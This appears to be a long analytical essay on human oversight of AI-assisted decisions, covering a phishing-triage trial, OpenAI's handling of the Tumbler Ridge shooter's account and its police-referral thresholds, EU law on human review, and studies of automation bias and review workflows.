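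The best experiment on wrong AI verdicts comes from Microsoft, which was testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to sort emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI's verdicts and reasons, and learned beforehand that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Each analyst judged 25 emails, and the researchers had replaced the AI's correct verdict with a wrong one on two of the emails.

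| AI verdict | Analysts wrong with AI | Analysts wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |

When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the threat as analysts who didn't. Each analyst saw one such email and 19 harmless ones that the AI had correctly cleared, so the verdicts added about 0.3 misses per analyst and prevented about four false alarms. Showing analysts the verdicts is worthwhile only if missing a malicious email is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

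Bono says that the analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. The data don't firmly support this, because each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, and the result is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The order of the emails may also have affected the results. Analysts with the AI saw everything it called malicious first, so the email it wrongly cleared came in a long run of harmless ones. A third group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, but the paper does not report how often that group missed the wrongly cleared emails.

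*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) suggests that people's first impressions of an AI last. In a simulation, people who received misleading advice early kept distrusting the AI after it improved, while others came to accept its advice almost automatically. This is weak evidence because some participants were not analysts. According to the paper, everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors cannot easily explain the differences between people.

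### Alerts that close themselves

Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it judges harmless, rather than only advising on them, and analysts see only the rest. Bono estimates that this helped analysts find between 3 and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they didn't have to read the emails the AI had cleared. Many analysts might welcome this arrangement. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they preferred tasks to be either fully human or fully automated, though their preferences don't show which works better.

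In the trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of the threats, all of which automatic closing would have missed. Bono nevertheless argues that people add little by checking the emails the AI clears, since they usually agree with it. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. An AI that finds 80% of these, and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, will flag 120 emails and close 880, including 24 malicious ones. If analysts checked all 880 and caught 54% of the malicious ones, they would find about 13, or one for every 68 emails they opened. An organisation might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the time, but it would then miss those 13 emails.

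Automatic closing also changes the kind of error. An analyst who closes the Moscow alert because an AI calls it harmless makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. The record shows who closed the alert, and a supervisor can ask why. If the software closes the alert itself, the analyst never sees it and misses the attack, which is an omission error. There is no analyst decision to review, and the override rate does not change. Unless the attack later causes visible damage, the closed alert looks the same as thousands of correctly closed ones.

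Automated systems can also learn such errors. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close, and warns that purely statistical models can fail on new kinds of activity. If analysts closed some alerts about real attacks because they looked familiar, the system will learn to close similar ones. This is another case of selective labels, since nobody finds out what caused an alert they never investigated.

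More accurate systems reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI working alone recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper says that experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real incidents, but it cites only unspecified "operational data". An organisation that let the AI close alerts could find its mistakes by having analysts investigate a random sample of the closed alerts. Bono's results suggest hiding the AI's verdict from those analysts, because people who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed far more threats than people who worked without AI.

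## How should reviewers decide whether a chatbot conversation signals real violence?

A reviewer at an AI company who reads violent messages usually has only the user's words to go on, whereas a security analyst who doubts a login can phone the account's owner. The same words could come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone planning an attack, and the reviewer has to decide whether to dismiss the conversation, ban the user or recommend telling the police.

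### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

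The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of a dispute that O'Leary's letter does not mention. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

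On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials the next day and did not mention her account at the meeting, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The day after the meeting, OpenAI asked for the police's contact details. After police named her, the company found that she had used a second account.

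In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts several months earlier. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers an account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the company's commitments.

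British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, after announcing the lawsuit in July. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Other plaintiffs make similar claims, but reports differ on how many employees saw a threat. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports 12, while Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports two. No court has ruled on these allegations.

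OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Outsiders could not check the claim about the messages while the full chat history was sealed. On 3 December, a judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

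### What "credible and imminent" required

A company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral in 2025 required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent "planning", which is narrower, because someone can be dangerous before they have a plan.

A rule that requires violence to be imminent can exclude most of the risk. Suppose a reviewer thinks a user has a 10% chance of attacking somebody one day, and that one in ten such attacks would come within a month. The chance of an attack within a month is then 1%, and a reviewer who applies the rule strictly has to ignore the other 9%. Van Rootselaar's attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent.

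One reason to require that a danger be imminent is that giving someone's private messages to the police is a serious step. Another is that a more distant danger may pass or give other people time to help. But waiting only works if someone can notice when the danger grows. A ban makes this less likely, because the company can no longer see the user's messages and nobody else knows there was a concern.

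A policy threshold also limits what a reviewer's judgement can achieve, because the rule prevents a referral even if the reviewer's 10% estimate is exactly right. The employees and managers in the reported dispute may have agreed about how dangerous Van Rootselaar was and disagreed only about how much danger justifies calling the police. The employees apparently could only advise, whereas a bail judge can override a recommendation.

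It would help if reviewers wrote down how likely they thought an attack was, and how soon it might happen, before they applied the policy. Managers who rejected a referral would then have to say whether they disputed the estimate or thought the risk too low to act on.

The new criteria let reviewers infer a risk that the user has not spelled out. That should help them recognise people like Van Rootselaar. It will probably also create more noise, since two reviewers are more likely to disagree about an implied plan than about a stated one.

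Some other technology companies' rules don't require harm to be imminent. Google's general emergency policy has long allowed it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules on violent content have long said that it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Both companies developed these rules for services such as email and social media, and the wording alone doesn't show how often they contact the police about a chatbot user.

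### What the reviewers could not see

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says reviewers look at the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. If the reviewers in June 2025 had the same access, they could tell whether Van Rootselaar kept returning to the subject of guns and whether her scenarios read like fiction.

They had no access to what the local police knew. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports that officers had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had once temporarily removed firearms. She had also reportedly made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. The article does not date these events, so some may have happened after the ban.

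Unlike a bail judge, the reviewers had no information that the software lacked, because both read the same messages. Other people knew the facts that might have settled the question. The police knew about the guns and OpenAI had the messages, but neither had both pieces of information, and only a referral could have combined them.

This is a strong argument for a lower threshold. A company can refer a conversation for review by someone with more information, even if the company doesn't expect an attack.

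We can't know what the police would have done if someone had called them. British Columbia's filing says that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". Perhaps officers would have connected the messages with the guns and made sure there were none in the house. But they already knew the family, and might have visited again and found no legal reason to act.

### Judging the decision after the attack

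People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on judgements of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had followed. Most of them called the decision negligent, although they had instructions to ignore the outcome.

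Anyone who reads Van Rootselaar's messages now is in the second group's position. A fairer assessment would also consider the users who worried OpenAI's staff at the time but did not go on to attack anyone. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a summer 2025 meeting at which staff discussed about ten cases. In one, a Texas teenager had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

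Based on what newspapers have published, the Texan's conversations sound more alarming than Van Rootselaar's. Someone who read both files that summer and could refer only one might well have chosen his. He may have been dangerous too, and most of her messages have not been made public.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar has the same weakness, because the company already knew what she had done. OpenAI could test the new criteria better by mixing her file with 100 others that reviewers considered in 2025, removing the names and giving the files to people who don't know the outcomes. If they referred her and five others, the criteria would look well targeted, but if they referred her and 60 others, the criteria would have included her mainly because they included most people.

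If staff did urge managers to call the police in June 2025, before the attack, at least some people saw a danger without the benefit of hindsight. Messages or minutes from that month would be much better evidence of this than anyone's memory. We would still need to know how often the same people had recommended calling the police about users who turned out to be harmless.

### Ten real plans in a million conversations

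Real plans are so rare that even accurate reviewers can refer more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 conversations signal a real plan. A filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the rest, or one in a thousand. Reviewers then refer 90% of the real cases they see and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, they refer about eight real cases (9 × 0.9) and 50 harmless ones (1,000 × 0.05).

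These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. In this example, only 14% of referrals concern a real plan, even though both stages look accurate. Without the reviewers, less than 1% would.

The company can lower the threshold by telling reviewers to refer less certain cases or by making the filter more sensitive. The table gives averages, and the changes in accuracy are also invented.

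| | Real plans referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter reviewers (refer 60% of real cases, 1% of false ones) | 5.4 | 10 | 35% |
| Starting point (90% and 5%) | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| More lenient threshold for referral (98% and 20%) | 8.8 | 200 | 4% |
| More sensitive filter (catches all 10, wrongly flags 10,000), reviewers as at the start | 9.0 | 500 | 2% |

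Each step down the table adds more harmless referrals for every extra real plan found. Moving from the strict reviewers to the starting point adds about 15 harmless referrals per extra plan. From there, telling reviewers to refer less certain cases adds about 210 per extra plan, and making the filter more sensitive instead adds 500. The more sensitive filter also gives reviewers ten times as many conversations to read, and tired or hurried reviewers might be less accurate than assumed in the table.

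An extra referral is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If police would prevent half of the planned attacks they heard about, the 210 harmless referrals for each planned attack reported become 420 for each attack prevented. Lowering the threshold for referral is then worthwhile if an attack is more than 420 times as bad as a needless police contact. Many people would agree that a mass shooting is that much worse, but perhaps not a fist fight.

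A better filter could reduce false referrals without missing more plans. In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reports OpenAI's claim that its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse could cut the images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. The same improvement in the invented filter would reduce harmless referrals from 50 to about 26, if reviewers still referred 5% of the false flags. They might refer a larger share, because a better filter would probably first remove the flags that are easiest to recognise as harmless. Violent plans are also harder to identify than abusive images, because an image can itself prove abuse but a violent message rarely proves a plan.

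### How trained teams assess a threat

Schools and police forces have dealt with ambiguous threats for much longer than AI companies have. Many use threat assessment, in which a small team gathers information about a person from several sources and decides how to reduce the risk. A school's team might include an administrator, a psychologist and a police officer. The US Secret Service, which developed much of the method, distinguishes between making a threat and posing one, because many people who make threats never mean to carry them out and some attackers never threaten anyone.

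The Secret Service and the US Department of Education studied 37 school attacks for their *Safe School Initiative* report (2002). Fewer than a fifth of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand, but in about four-fifths of the attacks, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning it. Reviewers who acted only on explicit threats would therefore miss many attackers, which supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a stated target, means and timing. However, the study included only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless students talk the same way.

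Assessors ask what the person's grievance is, whether they have shown an unusual interest in past attacks, whether they can get a weapon, and whether they have taken any practical step toward an attack. They also ask whether the person feels hopeless, has a trusted adult to talk to, and gives an account that fits what other people have seen. The psychologist Dewey Cornell developed a method for schools in Virginia that separates transient threats, such as a joke or an angry remark that the student takes back, from substantive ones, in which the intent to harm lasts.

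A chat reviewer can answer some of the questions in a threat assessment. A long conversation may contain a grievance, show a user returning to the same idea for weeks, or move from a made-up school to a real one. But the reviewer can't interview a teacher or check whether there is a gun in the house, so reviewers can start a threat assessment but rarely finish one. It would make sense for reviewers to ask whether a local team would want to investigate, which requires less certainty than deciding that an attack is imminent.

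How much evidence reviewers should require also depends on what their team can do in response. A school can arrange counselling, speak to parents or have someone check in with a student every day. If a company's referral can only lead to armed officers at the door, the company should need stronger evidence. OpenAI has added one milder option. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

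### Should companies refer more people?

Supporters of wider referral argue that the potential harm is severe and that other people may know things the company's reviewers don't, since reviewers see only one part of a person's life. They also argue that a ban does not protect potential victims. Some think a private company should not make this decision alone. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, notes that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to decide by themselves whether to report such concerns.

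The most direct objection is that more harmless people would face the police. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown points to earlier systems that flagged innocent people, such as parents who had photographed their child in the bath. OpenAI has also cited the distress that a young person and their family can feel when officers arrive unannounced.

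*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction, though the referral may still have protected the boy.

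Referring more conversations to the police could also discourage other users from asking for help. Users tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and many of them are in distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If fear of the police led one in a thousand of them to stop asking for help, that would be 1,200 people a week.

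OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A person who has both suicidal and violent thoughts may not know which rule applies, and may mention neither. There is no good evidence yet on how many people react this way. The harm from their silence also depends on whether the chatbot was helping them, which plaintiffs in several lawsuits against OpenAI dispute.

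These objections are stronger against a more sensitive filter than against a modestly lower threshold for human reviewers. A more sensitive filter shows employees many more private conversations, most of them harmless, while a lower threshold mainly changes what happens to conversations that an employee has already read.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of over 800 a year. Before the company changed its approach, it made about 15 to 30 a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. If both figures count the same thing, the new rate is more than 26 times the higher of those earlier figures.

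OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the number of referrals is not evidence of that. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many users or conversations they came from. Among 200 referrals, about 28 would concern real plans if the share were 14%, as in the invented example, and eight if it were 4%.

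Even complete police records would leave some of this uncertain. Suppose officers visit a referred user, the family locks away its guns, and no attack follows. The referral may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have intended one. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because the police response changes the outcome researchers need to see. Arrests are a poor substitute for that outcome, since police can arrest an innocent person or help a dangerous one without making an arrest.

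OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not said whether the report will include the number of referrals in each country or what police found when they followed up. The share of referrals in which officers found a weapon, a written plan or a frightened target would be more useful than the total. That share would still leave out people whom reviewers decided not to refer, and the company usually learns that it should have referred someone only if that person attacks.

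## What makes human review more than a formality?

Human reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge messages, and in Spain a police officer handles every VioGén rating. We can't tell from their involvement alone whether it improved the decisions. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading the case delays the decision and lets others blame the reviewer if it is wrong. European lawmakers have nonetheless made human review one of their main protections against bad automated decisions.

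### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The developer has to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, reverse that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine too little.

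The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judge interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software that drafts part of a judgment in this category, but excludes software that only transcribes hearings. The Act also classes AI that prioritises emergency calls as high-risk. A points table that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

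These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that extended the deadlines and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The rules for courts and the other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The deadline for certain systems that public authorities use is 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

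Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators say that an employee's token approval is not enough to avoid this rule, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A separate directive has a similar rule for criminal prosecutions and punishment, which the GDPR does not cover.

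None of these laws specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge even to define when oversight is "effective". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias often requires knowing the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows. They also object that the Act makes developers responsible for awareness of the bias, although it occurs in the workplace. A software company can put a warning beside a hotline score, but it doesn't decide how many calls are waiting. Awareness may not achieve much anyway, since warning Skitka's students about the bias only partly helped.

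### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, thinks rules like these rest on a mistaken assumption. His survey of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), found that they expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people often can't do. Requiring human review therefore makes a faulty tool look safe without making it safe. This helps an agency to adopt the tool, and the requirement also shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to frontline staff.

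The fault in Allegheny County's tool shows how this could happen. Suppose a screener had dismissed a report because missing records made the score too low, and the child had later come to harm. The county could have said that a trained person made the final decision, even though that person had only minutes to find a mistake in the county's own database queries.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before it could adopt the tool.

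People do sometimes catch errors, as Allegheny's staff did, so Green's claim has exceptions. But occasional successes are not enough for a law that relies on every reviewer. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, only about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm.

Human review can provide accountability as well as accuracy. A defendant can argue with a judge, and the judge has to give reasons and answer for the sentence. I think this is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't show that the person will catch the tool's mistakes. An agency that keeps a reviewer for this reason shouldn't tell the public that they will. A reviewer can fairly take responsibility only with enough time to examine the case and the power to change the outcome.

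Waiting for evidence also has a practical drawback, because people keep making decisions the old way in the meantime, and the old way may be worse. Dane County's trial began in 2017, and its final report appeared in 2024. But the Colorado hotline trial enrolled its families in less than a year and a half, so a test need not always delay a useful tool for as long as Dane County's did.

### Why public approval is weak evidence

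People tend to see a machine's decision as less fair than a human judge's. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review removes this difference. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

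Adding a human reviewer removed the fairness gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. In an earlier version with over 4,800 observations, summarised by ACLE (2025), the researchers randomly varied whether participants read about a thorough review or a brief one, and even the brief review closed the gap.

These ratings can't show that review works, because participants judged a description of the procedure and couldn't see how many errors it prevented. Suppose two courts use the same tool, which is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. In one court, the judges correct 50 of the errors and introduce 10 new ones, which leaves 60. In the other, the judges accept every recommendation, which leaves all 100. The public hears that judges reviewed the recommendations in both courts, and may approve of both equally.

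Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. If the public approves of a reviewer's signature as much as an hour of review, public opinion gives a court no reason to fund the review. Written reasons can also make a bad decision look legitimate. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, Henning and Langenbach (2024, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*) found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. But a language model can now write fluent reasons for almost any decision, including a wrong one.

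### Are people and machines better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

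The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. People with AI outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
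| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks had room for improvement. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about 12% of the hotel reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds. Someone who always knew which to trust would therefore be right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The people classifying birds came close to that, while those judging reviews would have done better by copying the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. If so, human review is least effective where the tool most clearly outperforms its reviewers.

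The overall loss is less certain for more recent studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis limited to generative AI, again found a loss. The researchers used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain extraction errors. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the results are more relevant to a judge using a chatbot than to one using a PSA score.

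A court can't conclude from these averages that it should let the machine decide. The researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, whereas a court has to choose in advance. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, and preventing a few disastrous errors may justify keeping a person involved even if the average is slightly worse. Where the law requires a human decision, it is more useful to know how much people improve with AI assistance than how they compare with the machine.

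### Deciding before seeing the advice

An agency can protect reviewers from anchoring by hiding the AI's recommendation until they have recorded their own answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants disliked the most effective ones the most.

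Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer over the task, despite the extra step.

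The method therefore suits cases where the reviewer has information the tool lacks and the tool's mistakes do serious harm. It could lower accuracy if the tool is much better than the reviewer. Even then, a supervisor can use the provisional answers to count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse.

### Explanations and warnings

An explanation can persuade people without helping them check the AI's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues found that explanations did reduce overreliance in maze tasks when they made checking the AI's route much easier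 than solving the maze.

This difference may be why the two meta-analyses had conflicting results. The 2024 one found no significant effect of explanations, while an exploratory analysis in the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. For the car thief, a useful explanation would list his points and the record behind each. His lawyer could then notice that the pending charge belongs to another man. A paragraph about why he seems dangerous would be harder to check and probably more persuasive.

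An explanation can also describe the tool's general faults. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a statement of how biased the model was. The statements made their decisions fairer. But a random number generator produced the bias figures, so the experiment tests how people respond to warnings, not whether anyone can produce accurate ones.

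Showing people how uncertain the AI is about each case has had mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Participants who saw the AI's confidence rightly relied on it more when it was confident, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. The researchers point out that a warning helps only if the person knows something that can correct the error. Doctors may have had that knowledge in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, where traffic-light ratings improved their scores.

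### Sending people only some of the cases

Reviewers could spend longer on difficult cases if they spent less time on easy ones. The best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), by Kristina Lång, Viktoria Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial with about 80,000 women. For half of them, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists found 244 cancers in that group, with 44% fewer readings than in the other group, where they found 203. Some of the gain may have come from the AI's marks on the images, which the radiologists also saw.

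A person still read every woman's images. An agency that removes people from low-scoring cases takes a bigger risk. It should have people recheck a random sample of those cases without seeing the machine's verdict, as should a security team whose software closes alerts by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and in 2024 the researchers found only three that had fixed such a division in advance.

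### Planted errors

Reviewers who almost never see an error may stop expecting one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Airport security services insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of bags, partly because people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The practice made people readier to report a target but no better at telling targets from other objects, so it should also cause more false alarms.

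Planted errors also provide cases with known answers, which an agency otherwise rarely has. But measuring one screener's accuracy takes a lot of them. If a screener catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%. Agencies could pool the results to assess the whole team, which takes fewer tests per person. Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes, and a planted report must never lead to an investigator visiting a real family's home.

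### Reasons, audits and feedback

People check more carefully when they expect to answer for their work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

Many agencies ask for reasons only when someone overrides the tool, which makes agreeing with it easier. Allegheny's high-risk default works similarly. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of agreements. Reviewers should say whether they doubt the prediction or accept it but weigh the harms differently, because only a doubt about the prediction can be tested against what happens next.

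A reviewer's reasons will be hard to assess without a record of what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion forum, asks whether a hospital whose doctor overrode an AI could show six months later which model version made the recommendation, how confident it was, and what else the doctor knew.

Auditing only the overrides can be badly misleading because it leaves out the errors that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers agree with a yes-or-no tool in 900 cases and override it in 100. Auditors check all the overrides and 100 of the agreements without knowing what the tool or the reviewers decided. They find that 60 overrides were right and 40 were wrong, a net gain of 20 correct decisions. They also find that five of the agreements were wrong, which suggests about 45 wrong decisions among the 900. The reviewers therefore caught 60 of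 the tool's roughly 105 errors, or 57%. With only five errors in the sample, the number the reviewers missed could be from about 20 to 100, so the auditors should check more agreements before judging the team.

Feedback on outcomes could help reviewers improve, as it seems to have helped the laypeople who predicted reoffending. It should include good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a bail judge should also hear about released defendants who came to court and stayed out of trouble.

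### A sentencing workflow

Suppose the car thief's court wants a risk score to inform his sentence. Staff first give both lawyers the points that make up the score and the records behind them, so the lawyers can correct mistakes. The judge hears the case and privately records a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then explains any change to that sentence in the final reasons. *Loomis* already requires reasons that don't depend on the score, and a provisional sentence would be better evidence of those reasons than the judge's later assurance.

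A language model could then compare the draft with the case file and generate a question about whether the judge has considered the hospital record from the day the thief missed court. The European Commission would exempt a tool like this from the high-risk rules if it only lists questions the draft has missed, without suggesting answers.

To find out whether the score helps, the court would have to withhold it in randomly chosen cases. If 30% of offenders normally reoffend and using the score lowers that to 27%, a trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reoffending rates also measure only part of what a sentence is meant to achieve. Several judges could decide sentences for the same anonymised files with and without the score, which would show whether it makes their sentences more alike.

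### A hotline workflow

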